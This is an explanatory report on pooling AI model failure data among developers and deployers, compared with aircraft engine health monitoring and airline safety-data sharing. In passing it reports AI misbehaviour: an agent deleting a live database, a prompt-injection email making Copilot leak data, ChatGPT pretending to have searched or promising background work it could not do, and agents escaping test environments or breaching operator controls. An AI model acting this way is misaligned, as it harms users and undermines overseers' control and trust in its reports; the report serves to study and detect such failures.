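# Sharing data on AI model failures between competing developers and deployers

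## What model failure data is, who holds it, and what pooling could show

Sharing AI failure data means giving records of how an AI model misbehaved to other companies that could learn from them. Both developers and deployers hold such records. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a model. A deployer uses a developer's model in its own product or operations, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. Airlines, carmakers and computer-security teams have long exchanged comparable data, sometimes with direct competitors. AI companies have done so only since 2025, and they still keep most of their records to themselves.

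The public sees a small, unrepresentative sample of model failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the general incident databases record harms only once they are public, which favours dramatic cases such as Replit's coding agent deleting a live database. Nobody collects the subtler failures that firms find internally.

Telemetry is the measurements a machine sends back while it works. AI failure telemetry is the records a running AI system produces that show it misbehaving, with enough context to understand the failure. Much of it now comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in a series of steps and use software tools along the way. A trace is the step-by-step record of one such run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning.

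### One failed run, seen from three places

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-support agent that looks up a shopper's order history before giving advice. When the agent hits the order system's request limit, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice. Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return a lamp that came with a 60-day return period. Without her order history, the system doesn't crash, and the agent writes a fluent reply that quotes the shop's usual 30 days.

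| Part of the run | Developer | Deployer (the shop) | User (the customer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's standing instructions and customer's question | Receives both; storage depends on the contract | Holds both | Sees her own question |
| Failed order lookup | Receives only what the shop's software passes to the model | Has the call and the error code, if it logs them | Sees nothing |
| Model's raw reasoning | Has access, if it keeps the run | Receives an opaque item it cannot read | Sees nothing |
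| Final answer | Produces it; storage depends on the contract | Holds it | Sees it |
| Lamp thrown away on day 40 | No record | No record, unless she complains | Knows |
| Model's training and change history | Holds it | No access | No access |

How long the developer keeps its share varies. When a deployer's software calls OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default stores prompts, responses and the outputs of its automatic classifiers for up to 30 days, though approved customers can exclude their content from those logs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default keeps no conversation content, except for 30 days with its Fable and Mythos models and for up to two years where its safety systems flag a session. Screenshots and files from tools that run on the deployer's side stay with the deployer. If the shop rents the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, the retained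 data stay in Amazon's environment, which makes Amazon a fourth holder.

Deployers cannot see the model's reasoning. OpenAI bills them for it but does not return the text, only an item that their software can pass back on the next call. Developers are also seeing less of their customers' interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a monitoring scheme in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer keeps the content and can choose to share it.

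Users have the least data on failures. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) notes that people who rely on an agent may have no access to its logs or permission histories. But they know a few things nobody else does, such as which accounts they let the agent use and what happened afterwards.

So no single party can reconstruct the lamp case. The shop can find the rate-limit error, but not the reasoning that led the model from a failed lookup to a confident answer. The developer may have that reasoning, but if the shop's software turned the error into an empty result, the developer's copy shows a customer with no orders, and the model's answer looks almost sensible.

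### Counts, incident records and traces

Failure telemetry comes at three levels of detail, and a firm may be willing to release one and not another.

The least revealing kind of data is an aggregate count, which becomes useful when it comes with a denominator, the number of runs among which the failures occurred. For example, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used AI graders at OpenAI to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four model releases. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. The researchers had fixed their forecast at 1.7, about a twentieth of that, before looking at the measurements from real use, and only a count from real use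 could expose the error. The sample left out business customers, coding traffic and everything that deployers send through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI's rates cover none of the runs of a shop like the one above.

A coded incident record describes one event in fixed fields, such as what triggered it and whether anyone suffered harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) assembles 487 of these records from public disclosures between 2022 and 2026. Such a collection can expose gaps in testing. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, covers only failures that an attacker sets off, while the registry includes 92 safety failures with no attacker. The registry cannot yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. Real harm followed in 24% of the records where a generative agent acted, but Kumar and colleagues say this figure reflects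 how they gathered the cases. Coarse codes can also hide differences in cause. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, which such codes would record as the same event.

An engineer needs the full trace to find the cause of a failure. Many agent failures show up only in the steps, for instance as a tool the agent never used or a loop it could not leave, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, meant that a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Working from the public advisories without a full trace, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway, two defects that need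 different repairs.

Some failures stand out only when someone compares thousands of traces. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that breaks traces into steps and groups similar steps across a collection. It is meant to catch, among other things, an unnecessary step that looks like a quirk in any one run but recurs in thousands of runs without raising an error. Traces are the most useful records for diagnosis but also the hardest to share, because they are the most likely to contain customers' private data and a firm's trade secrets.

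### How failures come to light in ordinary use

Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can share it, and tests before release catch only the kinds testers thought to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reported a way to search for the rest. The method, which OpenAI published in January 2026, relies on people reacting when a model fails them, even if they never say that it did.

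The method starts with past ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Reasoning models acting as judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. For each one, a judge assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, without being given a list of failures to look for. It then writes up what happened, quoting the conversation as evidence, and scores the severity from 0 to 7. Finally, the judges group the findings into themes.

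Conversations in which the user's mood dropped were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro in words that could mean deleting either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed rows and supplied code with no backup, and the user later reported that all the data was gone. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

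Two checks support the method. The judges' findings reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. More capable judges also did better on a separate test set with a higher share of problem cases. GPT-5 outperformed o3, and o3 outperformed o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at matching human experts' severity scores.

A doubling can help guide a search, but it is not a failure rate, and Sheahan gives no base rate. The search also depends on the user's reaction appearing in the conversation. The macro's fault was found only because the person it harmed returned to complain. The customer with the lamp has no reason to be upset on the day, and if she complains later, she will ring the shop. OpenAI also does not use deployers' traffic to improve its models unless they opt in. The best evidence of failures inside deployers' products is therefore often in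 complaint files that the developer never sees.

### Control incidents and near misses

Some failures matter more because the agent overstepped limits that people had set for it. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined this class of failure in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that also covers what to report to government. "Super intelligence", or SI, is their term for the advanced AI systems the guidance covers. A control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or to keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A control near miss is an occurrence that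 did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

The first definition doesn't depend on harm. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused a control incident even if it does nothing further and affects no outside party. People in aviation or medicine would usually call an event without damage a near miss. A pool that mixes the two usages would count the same kind of event as an incident in some reports and a near miss in others.

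In both categories the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so EchoLeak would not qualify. An agent that breaks into another company's server without direction can cause both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes events that imminently threaten a system, so some control near misses would already count as cybersecurity incidents.

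In the lamp case, the model did its job badly but stayed within its limits. The case is neither an attack nor a control incident, and most failure telemetry probably records failures of this kind.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes between these three words, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an association of large AI firms, and its members signed their own sharing agreement in March 2025.

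Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments to prevent problems. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. It usually goes one way, and a law or an order usually requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the damage and recovering, done mainly by the affected firm's own teams. When the shop repairs its order lookup, it is doing incident response. Telling other shops about the fault would be information sharing, and no regulator would expect a report.

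The Forum argues that near misses and early warnings belong in voluntary channels, because firms would describe fewer of them to peers if doing so could trigger a duty to report. Such duties would bind the Forum's own members, so its preference for narrow mandates also serves their interests. But the effect on incentives is hard to dispute, and it applies to any data pool that a regulator can access.

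### Suppliers, customers and rivals

Sharing also differs by who receives the data. Vertical sharing is between a supplier and its customer, as when the shop sends its trace to the developer. Horizontal sharing is between competitors at the same level, whether two shops or two developers.

Deployers of the same model are like airlines that fly the same type of engine. They compete for passengers, but a defect in the engine affects them all. Many deployers are in this position. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the share of deployments that depend on three model providers at over 80%. Rival developers are like rival engine makers, whose products do the same work but may not have the same faults.

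A developer already pools some failure data from its deployers, since all their runs pass through its model and some failures are visible in the text it retains. It misses failures where contracts keep the content from it, and those that show only in a deployer's records. The comparison with engines is also imperfect, because an airline does not rebuild the engine it buys, while each deployer adds its own instructions and tools to the model. Two deployers of one model may therefore meet different failures.

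### What a pool could detect

The case for pooling is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a model fails in a certain way once in a million runs, and ten deployers each make 300,000 runs. One sighting could be a fluke or a labelling error, so say that an engineer wants three before opening an investigation. If λ is the expected number of sightings, the Poisson formula for rare events gives the chance of three or more:

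P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

For one deployer λ is 0.3, and for the pool it is 3.

| Who is looking | Expected sightings | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer | 0.3 | 26% | 0.4% |
| Ten deployers pooled | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| Pool that detects half the failures | 1.5 | 78% | 19% |
| Pool where two of the ten run the affected model | 0.6 | 45% | 2.3% |

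Even without a pool, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the ten deployers sees the failure once. Pooling helps them recognise a repeat. The chance that any one deployer sees the failure three times alone is about 3.5%, compared with 58% for the pool. Raising the pool's chance to 95% would take about 6.3 million runs. For a failure that occurs once in ten million runs, this pool is no better placed than a single deployer was for the failure in the earlier example.

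The figures assume that runs are independent, but if an agent retries a broken task, failures arrive in bursts. With bursts of three, one deployer's chance of three sightings rises to about 10%, while the pool's rises only to 63%, and three sightings from one burst count as a single piece of evidence. The figures also assume that deployers run similar tasks, but a failure that only tax questions provoke will appear only at the tax firm.

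The second assumption is consistent detection. A pool that misses half the failures loses two-thirds of its chance of reaching three. Contributors must also agree on when two failures are the same. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical rule, which is to count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. The paper addresses the related problem of how to bound the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has yet recorded. In the basic setting, with independent runs and a fixed mix of tasks, that chance never rises as records accumulate. The paper extends the method to a changed mix of tasks and to cheap, imperfect failure labels, both of which a real pool would face.

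The third assumption, that everyone runs one model, matters most. If only two of the ten deployers run the affected model, the chance of three sightings drops to 2.3%. The pooled rate also understates the risk to those two deployers, because it is one in five million, a fifth of the rate they actually face. Every record therefore needs to include the exact model version.

Different models share some failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tested 22 combinations of model and surrounding software, and sorted 1,244 explained failures into 536 types. Related combinations had more types in common, and some specific errors persisted when the model or the software changed. Rival developers can therefore learn from one another's failures. If one developer shares a description of a failure and a test that reproduces it, the others can check whether their own models have the same fault. Adding up their failure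 counts would not show this.

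## Aircraft engine health monitoring: how airlines and engine makers share data

Engine health monitoring means measuring a jet engine in flight and sending the readings to engineers on the ground, who look for wear and damage. It is a long-running case of vertical sharing, since the airline flies the engine and its maker interprets the readings. The main makers of large engines are Rolls-Royce, Pratt & Whitney, GE Aerospace and CFM International, which GE owns jointly with the French firm Safran. An airline has data only on its own engines, but the maker can compare engines of the same type across many airlines and tell when one behaves oddly.

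Airlines used to analyse engine data themselves. *Health Management at Rolls-Royce* (Calhoun, 2009) describes how, in the 1970s, a flight engineer wrote down cockpit readings during cruise and the paper went by post to the airline's engineers. By the 1990s aircraft recorded the readings automatically, but airlines still analysed them. By 2009 specialist companies were doing the analysis, using their knowledge of the whole fleet.

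### From sensor to alert

Waters, who was chief engineer for health monitoring at Rolls-Royce, describes the company's system in *Engine Health Management*. His example is the Trent 900, which powers the Airbus A380. About 25 permanent sensors measure temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds, vibration and the state of the fuel and oil systems. A magnetic detector catches metal particles in the oil, a sign of worn bearings or gears. Exhaust gas temperature, fan speed and fuel flow matter most for tracking an engine's condition over time, because a worn engine burns more fuel and runs hotter to produce the same thrust.

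A computer on the aircraft compiles the readings into short reports. It takes one snapshot each during take-off, climb and cruise, and writes a summary at the end of the flight. If something unusual happens, such as a temperature above its limit, it adds a brief history of the key readings. The reports travel by radio or satellite, so engineers can read them before the aircraft lands. They are sent over ACARS, an aviation messaging network that typically limits each report to about 3 kilobytes.

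Newer aircraft also record continuously. According to Aviation Maintenance Magazine, they can store readings every second of a flight. The resulting file is under a gigabyte but too large for the in-flight link, so the aircraft sends it after arrival. Pratt & Whitney's GTF engine produces nearly four million pieces of data per flight. Airbus told Derber, in *MRO Memo*, that the older snapshot reports were never designed for prediction, which needs an unbroken series of readings. The snapshots remain useful because they arrive sooner.

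On the ground, software first corrects each reading for flight conditions, since any engine runs hotter on a hot day or at high thrust. It then compares the corrected value with those from the engine's earlier flights to detect a gradual drift or sudden change. The maker can also compare the engine with the rest of the fleet. AirInsight notes that Pratt & Whitney does this for airlines on its hourly service contracts, and that the comparison must allow for local conditions because airborne sand wears engines faster in the Middle East.

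When the software flags something, a human analyst checks it before anyone contacts the airline. A false alert can send mechanics to inspect a healthy engine, and Calhoun warns that false alarms also undermine the system's credibility. If the analyst confirms the alert, Rolls-Royce's engineers send the airline a likely cause, a way to confirm it and a deadline. They might recommend an inspection in several weeks for gradual wear, or within two or three flights for a sudden change, but the airline decides what to do.

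Waters reports that monitoring "mitigated 75 per cent of potential civil engine in-flight events" in 2008. That figure comes from the company selling the service, and it depends on a judgement about which events would have happened without monitoring.

### A falling temperature margin

Certification sets a maximum exhaust gas temperature (EGT) for take-off, called the redline. The distance below it is the engine's margin, which Bentley (2018) defines as:

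EGT margin = redline temperature − peak take-off temperature

If the limit for an engine's exhaust gas temperature is 950 °C and the temperature peaks at 890 °C during take-off, the margin is 60 °C. As blade tips and seals wear, gas leaks past them, the engine runs hotter and the margin shrinks. Airlines plan to remove the engine when the margin reaches zero.

Aircraft Commerce (2008) gives typical figures for the CFM56-7B, which powers the Boeing 737. The highest-thrust version starts with up to 60 °C of margin. It loses 11 to 15 °C in its first 1,000 flights and 4 to 6 °C in every 1,000 after that. At the midpoints of these ranges, an engine that starts with 60 °C has 47 °C left after 1,000 flights and loses the rest over the next 9,400. The airline can therefore expect to remove the engine after about 10,400 flights, or a little over six years at typical use.

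Suppose a stone chips a compressor blade after 6,000 flights. The pilots notice nothing, but the margin drops by 8 °C over the next few flights.

| Flights since new | Expected margin | Margin with the chipped blade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 °C | 60 °C |
| 1,000 | 47 °C | 47 °C |
| 6,000 | 22 °C | 14 °C |
| 8,800 | 8 °C | 0 °C |
| 10,400 | 0 °C | – |

The analyst has to rule out a faulty sensor. Pressure and temperature readings on either side of the compressor show that it has become less efficient, and the vibration pattern has changed, so three independent signs point to the same part. The maker asks for an inspection within two or three flights. A mechanic looks inside with a thin camera probe called a borescope, finds the chip and smooths it without taking the engine off the wing. Without the repair, the damage could have spread until the airflow through the compressor broke down, which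 is called a surge.

If the lost efficiency does not come back, the margin will now run out after about 8,800 flights. That leaves the airline 2,800 flights, or some 20 months, to book a repair shop and find a spare engine. It removes the engine at 8,500 flights, on a date it chose. The shop restores the margin to perhaps 42 °C, and at the same rates of wear the next run lasts about 6,800 flights, 65% of the 10,400 the airline first expected from the new engine. An engineer at the repair firm MTU gave Aircraft Commerce the same percentage for high-thrust engines.

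Advance notice is valuable because a visit to the repair shop often costs more than $3–4 million and shops are full, according to Emerton's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026). But temperature margin is unusually well suited to monitoring because it declines fairly regularly. Lower-thrust versions of the same engine are mostly removed when certain parts reach a fixed number of flights, whatever the engine's temperature margin. Some defects also need a physical inspection. In March 2025, 648 aircraft with GTF engines, 28% of that fleet, stood idle, mainly because of flawed metal in the engines' disks. Mechanics had to take the engines apart to check the disks, even though the GTF is among the most closely monitored engines in service.

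### Why airlines hand the data over, and what worries them

Airlines and engine makers share data mainly because of their service contracts. Under "power by the hour", which Rolls-Royce sells as TotalCare, an airline pays for each hour an engine runs, and the maker covers the cost of maintaining it. A breakdown costs both of them money, so both gain if the maker sees trouble early. According to Waters, about half of Rolls-Royce's civil fleet was under long-term service agreements. Just before Pratt & Whitney's GTF engine entered service, AirInsight expected such contracts to cover about 80% of GTF deliveries, compared with 60% for the company's V2500 and 40% for earlier engines. Without such a contract, Pratt & Whitney had to negotiate for the data separately.

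Airlines still worry about what happens to their data. Nick Ward of Rolls-Royce said in Computer Weekly's *Fly by data* that they do not want to hand it over without knowing how it will be used, and "don't want it sold back to them." Rolls-Royce responded by leaving ownership with the airline, paying for the data links and returning its analysis free of charge. In 2019 it planned to do this with more than 200 airline customers through its Blue Data Thread scheme, which it was still extending in 2025.

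Another worry is that airlines depend on manufacturers for data from their own aircraft. A4E, Europe's largest airline association, complains in its position paper *EU Data Act* (2022) that airlines do not know what data their aircraft produce or why. To get all of it, they have to use the manufacturer's hardware and software. Such an airline cannot check whether the manufacturer's analysis used the right readings, and will find it harder to move its repairs elsewhere.

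### Owners, lessors and repair shops

For years the industry argued about who owned the data. Barnier (2018), in *Data ownership, an issue that is still far from being resolved*, reported that aircraft manufacturers claimed it as their own, while repair firms and equipment makers insisted that it belonged to airlines. Boeing preferred to ask who could create the most value from the data, and said that it could. Berger (2019), in *Data Ownership Panel Discussion*, quoted the chairman of Lufthansa Technik, a large repair company, who warned of a "digital-knowledge monopoly". He said that new aircraft could send encrypted data straight to the manufacturer, and that airlines would then struggle to get their own readings.

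Manufacturers replied that the data could expose their designs. Lufthansa Group's *EU wants to promote the use and fair exchange of industrial data* (2022) rejects this, arguing that nobody can reproduce an aircraft or a component by analysing how it operates. Lufthansa had a commercial interest in making this argument because it owns the maintenance company Lufthansa Technik, but the argument is strong for temperatures and pressures.

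Leasing companies own many of the engines but often cannot get the data when they need it, even if their contracts give them the right to it. Aviation Week's *Data Dilemma For Engine Lessors* quotes Justin Phelan of Engine Lease Finance, whose leases entitle the company to all data its engines generate. In most cases, the airline does not authorise the maker to release it. Some airlines cite their right to "quiet enjoyment" of the engine, a leasing-law term for use without interference. The lessor gets the trend data when the lease ends, which is too late to use it to plan a repair or take the engine back early.

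Independent repair shops have the weakest position because they have no such promise to enforce. AirInsight predicted that they would be unable to match the makers' service without the data, and that many would have to join the makers' networks. Emerton finds that all-inclusive hourly contracts and restrictive licences have limited their access to the newest engines. They are not entirely shut out, though, since Air France-KLM's repair business built Prognos, a monitoring system that covers engines from several makers.

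So far, formal agreements have improved repair shops' access to manuals and parts more than their access to health data. In January 2026, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, renewed a deal with CFM that lets airlines and independent shops use CFM's technical manuals and repair instructions. According to CFM's chief executive, quoted in IATA (2026), close to 40 shops compete to overhaul the CFM56, and CFM does only about a third of the overhauls. In September 2026, after an EU competition inquiry, Pratt & Whitney Canada dropped contract terms that could have limited independent suppliers' access to used parts. IATA welcomed the change but noted that it covers only two families of propeller engines.

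### The 2024 statement on aircraft data

In October 2024 IATA, the airlines' association, agreed common principles with Airbus, Embraer and Rolls-Royce. IATA (2024) presented them as a way to put airlines in control of the data from their aircraft. The full text, *Statement of Principles and Best Practices Regarding Aircraft Operational Data (AOD)*, defines operational data as data that an aircraft and its engines, components and sensors generate after delivery, in flight or on the ground. The definition covers only data that can be downloaded from the aircraft, and it excludes design and production information and "derived or inferred data or analysis".

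The last exclusion matters most. In the chipped-blade case, the take-off temperature is operational data, but the fleet's normal curve and the diagnosis of compressor damage are derived analysis. The margin may be too, because it is calculated. So unless a contract says otherwise, the airline controls the readings and the maker keeps the fleet knowledge needed to interpret them.

| Principle | What it means for the airline |
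|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody may extract data from an aircraft without its operator's prior written consent |
| Transparency | Manufacturers must document what data the aircraft generates and how it is used |
| Sharing | The airline controls who receives the data, subject to regulations and contracts |
| Accessibility | The airline can obtain, hold, analyse and use the data without hindrance |
| Responsible use | The airline has a responsibility to give manufacturers data for improving safety, and may choose to give it for reliability |

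The final principle separates a duty from a choice, but the statement does not define the boundary between safety and reliability. A single engine reading can be relevant to both. The sudden drop in margin indicated a possible surge, which is a safety concern, but it also helped the airline book a repair shop, improving reliability and cost.

Either side may label some data "sensitive" for reasons such as privacy law, product security or trade secrets. Under IATA's guidance, whoever applies the label must justify it, and the contract must record it. The contract can then restrict access and onward sharing, but the airline must still consent to extraction and keeps the right to know about the data.

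Rolls-Royce was the only big engine maker to join the statement at the start, and IATA's page on the principles lists no later signatories. The principles are also subject to the contracts between the parties, so a manufacturer with a strong bargaining position can still limit what an airline may do.

### What European law changed

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, writes some of the same rights into law. Users of connected products can obtain the data those products generate and have that data sent to a company of their choice, such as a repair shop. Watson Farley & Williams' *The EU Data Act* (2024), a law firm's guide for the aviation industry, describes two limits. A manufacturer can refuse to share specific data if it shows that revealing a trade secret would very probably cause it serious economic damage. Nobody may use the data to build a competing product.

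The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that the ban on competing products does not expressly extend to competing services. An independent repair shop may therefore be able to use an airline's engine data to compete with the engine maker's service business, though not to design an engine.

Airlines had asked for ownership of the data, or at least control, but the Act gave them a right of access. According to the guide, ownership remains unclear. The Act does not deal specifically with aircraft that change hands or are leased, so it does not clearly settle the lessors' complaint either. Its effects will also take time to appear. The duty to design products that give users direct access to their data applies only to products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, and the rules on unfair contract terms will not reach many older long-term contracts until September 2027.

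### A broker between airline and maker

SITA, a technology company owned by the air transport industry, offered a service called e-Aircraft DataHub to address the airlines' distrust. According to BINDT's *SITA recruits Rolls-Royce*, SITA acknowledged that airlines' reluctance to give manufacturers sensitive data had "hampered progress". The airline authorises certain files, and the DataHub decodes and filters them and sends each manufacturer or repair firm only what the airline has selected for it. Avionics International reported that Rolls-Royce was the launch customer and that several airlines were testing the service. The decoding software came from Safran, itself an engine maker.

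Pratt & Whitney joined the service in April 2022 (AviTrader, 2022). SITA still offers it on its *e-Aircraft DataHub* page, where it advertises that airlines can avoid sending sensitive data through the aircraft manufacturer. It is harder to judge how widely airlines use the service, because SITA doesn't give the number of users there.

Two rival engine makers now receive data through the same broker, which delivers one airline's chosen data to one chosen partner. The broker does not pool the makers' records or publish a common failure rate, as a neutral host might.

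### What rival engine makers tell each other

Public accounts of these schemes don't show Rolls-Royce, GE and Pratt & Whitney exchanging engine health data with one another. *Data Interoperability for Aerospace IVHM Systems* (Rajamani, Whitfield and Kumar, 2019) describes data as mostly staying "within the four walls" of each company, with few standards for moving them. Barnier wrote that when Boeing and Airbus both began offering data services for any aircraft, each was determined to keep the other from accessing its data. GE and Safran work together, but as partners in the same engine.

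Some lessons still reach other companies through the regulator. After an Airbus A321 suffered compressor stalls while climbing, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines with that engine series to check their temperature records. If both engines on an aircraft had lost more than 80 °C of margin, the airline had to inspect the compressors and, even if both engines passed, replace one of them. A later FAA directive lowered the threshold to 75 °C and, for certain engine models, required the removal of older software as a permanent fix. One airline's problem thus led to public rules that every operator of the engine had to follow and that rival engine makers could read.

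Engine health monitoring is therefore a precedent for a deployer sending failure data to its developer, but not for OpenAI and Anthropic exchanging such data. Airlines pool safety data with their direct competitors, but through separate programmes. Yet rival engines can have the same weakness, as the *ProbeAgent* tests showed for rival AI models. Emerton lists early turbine blade wear in both the GTF and CFM's competing LEAP engine.

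### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The most basic difference between engine data and AI data is where they arise. An engine's readings start on the airline's aircraft, so the airline has real control over them if its consent is needed to extract them. A hosted AI model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, so a shop has to send its text there to use the model. The shop's main concern is therefore what the developer may store and use afterwards. Customers' own access to data also differs, since an airline can hold every downloadable reading from its engine, while OpenAI's customers cannot read the model's raw reasoning. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines is closer to the airline's position.

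An engine can stay on the wing for six years, which is long enough to build up a detailed history. A developer may replace a model within months, and figures for the old version may not apply to the new one. But AI runs accumulate much faster than flights, so a widely used model can produce a baseline in days. Engines also change. An upgrade to the CFM56-7B added about 10 °C of margin, and the FAA's fix for the stalls involved software. The larger problem for AI, compared with these version changes, is that each deployer adds its own instructions and tools to the model.

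**Physical limits and open-ended behaviour.** An engine has a redline, and physics links a hotter exhaust to a few likely causes. A language model has no single such reading. In the lamp case, the wrong answer about the return period was as fluent as a right one. Some parts of an AI product can still be measured, such as the share of order lookups that fail or the number of times an agent repeats a step, and a jump in either would deserve an inspection. Correcting for conditions is harder. Engineers can adjust a temperature for a hot day, but there is no comparable formula for a week when customers ask harder questions. Even with engines, Calhoun advises makers to expect unforeseen failures, because parts interact in unexpected ways, and to keep the system flexible enough to catch them.

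An AI trace from the shop may contain a customer's name, address and complaint, whereas an engine temperature reading contains nothing about the passengers. Under the 2024 aviation statement, "sensitive" data are a subset that the parties can handle separately, but in AI traces that subset could include most of what an engineer needs. Lufthansa's argument that operating data cannot reveal a design is also weaker for AI, because a rival can train its own model on another model's outputs. Some deployers compete with the developer whose model they use, which gives both sides another reason not to share data.

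Calhoun says that an engine is safe without health monitoring and that monitoring mainly helps airlines make better economic decisions. Regulators certify the engine before it carries passengers. AI developers have no comparable certificate, and some AI failures become known only in use. Missing or selective telemetry is therefore a more serious weakness for AI than for engines.

When an airline pays for an engine by the flying hour, the engine maker bears part of the cost if the engine stops working. This gives the airline some assurance that the maker will use the airline's data to prevent the next failure. An AI developer that charges by the amount of text its model processes is paid for wrong answers as well as right ones, and is paid again if the agent has to retry. A deployer could ask for a contract closer to the airline's, with payment for completed tasks or a refund for failed ones.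 The developer would then need the deployer's records to check the bill, and would have a financial reason to learn from them.

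## Airlines and carmakers that pool safety data through a neutral host

US airlines have pooled safety data with their direct competitors since 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. In 2018 a group of carmakers adapted the idea for road safety. Members of both schemes learn from their rivals' data, rather than from customers' data as an engine maker does. Both schemes use a neutral host, MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE competes with none of the contributors, keeps their records confidential and releases only agreed results.

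### How airlines pool flight data and crew reports

ASIAS started with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators, including some that fly helicopters or private aircraft. They contribute recorder data, which show how an aircraft flew, and reports in which pilots and mechanics describe what went wrong. Each source fills gaps in the other. For example, a recorder may show that an aircraft came in too fast, while the pilot explains in a report that a controller had asked the crew to hurry. ASIAS adds reports from air traffic controllers and position data from radar and from the signals that aircraft broadcast.

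In the early design, as Flight Safety Foundation described it, the data stayed on separate private and government servers, and analysts ran queries across all of them. The airlines' data are de-identified, meaning that the names of people and of the airline are removed. This does not always hide the source. If only one airline flies a certain aircraft into a small airport, any report about that aircraft at that airport points to that airline.

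An executive board with members from government and industry must authorise each analysis by MITRE's analysts, according to ASIAS. The board can order studies to examine a specific problem, track a known risk, look for unknown risks or check whether an earlier safety measure worked. Even the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, has limited access. Avionews' *US Aviation industry, FAA share safety information with NTSB* reported an agreement between the FAA, airlines and unions to give the NTSB summarised information.

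In return, each airline can compare itself with the industry. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 of its landings at one airport follow an approach that was too steep or too fast. Its own data cannot show whether the cause is its training or the airport. If the pooled rate there is also 4, the airport's procedures are worth examining, but if the pooled rate is 1, the airline should look at its own pilots. NBAA, the US business aviation association, says many operators fly too little to understand their risks from their own data.

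Each airline can compare itself with an industry benchmark, but the results are de-identified, so airlines cannot use them to rank one another. A ranking would also damage the data. Airlines that encourage staff to report log more events, so a ranking would make them look more dangerous and give them a reason to discourage reports.

Findings reach cockpits mainly through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group that agrees on safety measures. Analysts then use ASIAS data to check whether those measures worked as intended, Flight Safety Foundation reported. MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* credits the programme with helping to improve US aviation safety "dramatically". But MITRE is the host and is judging its own work, and a general improvement does not show which procedures changed because of pooled data.

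Other aviation schemes have different hosts. Pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and publishes the reports without names. IATA, which answers to airlines and not to a regulator, hosts a global exchange of flight data and incident reports. ASIAS sits between the two, because the FAA pays for it but a third party handles the data. NBAA says this arrangement reassures operators with privacy concerns.

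### What the law protects

Airlines would hesitate to give the FAA candid safety reports if a journalist could then request copies. A federal regulation known as 14 CFR Part 193 addresses this. Under FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the agency can issue an order that designates a type of information as protected. It must first find that:

- people provide the information voluntarily;
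- the information concerns safety or security;
- disclosure would discourage people from providing it;
- receiving it helps the FAA do its job;
- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety and security duties.

Once the order is in place, the FAA refuses freedom-of-information requests for the material. It can share the material with another agency only if that agency explains in writing why it needs the material and promises to protect it. If someone subpoenas the material, the FAA consults the company that submitted it and releases it only if both agree or a court orders the release. These rules still applied in June 2026 (eCFR, *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, 2026).

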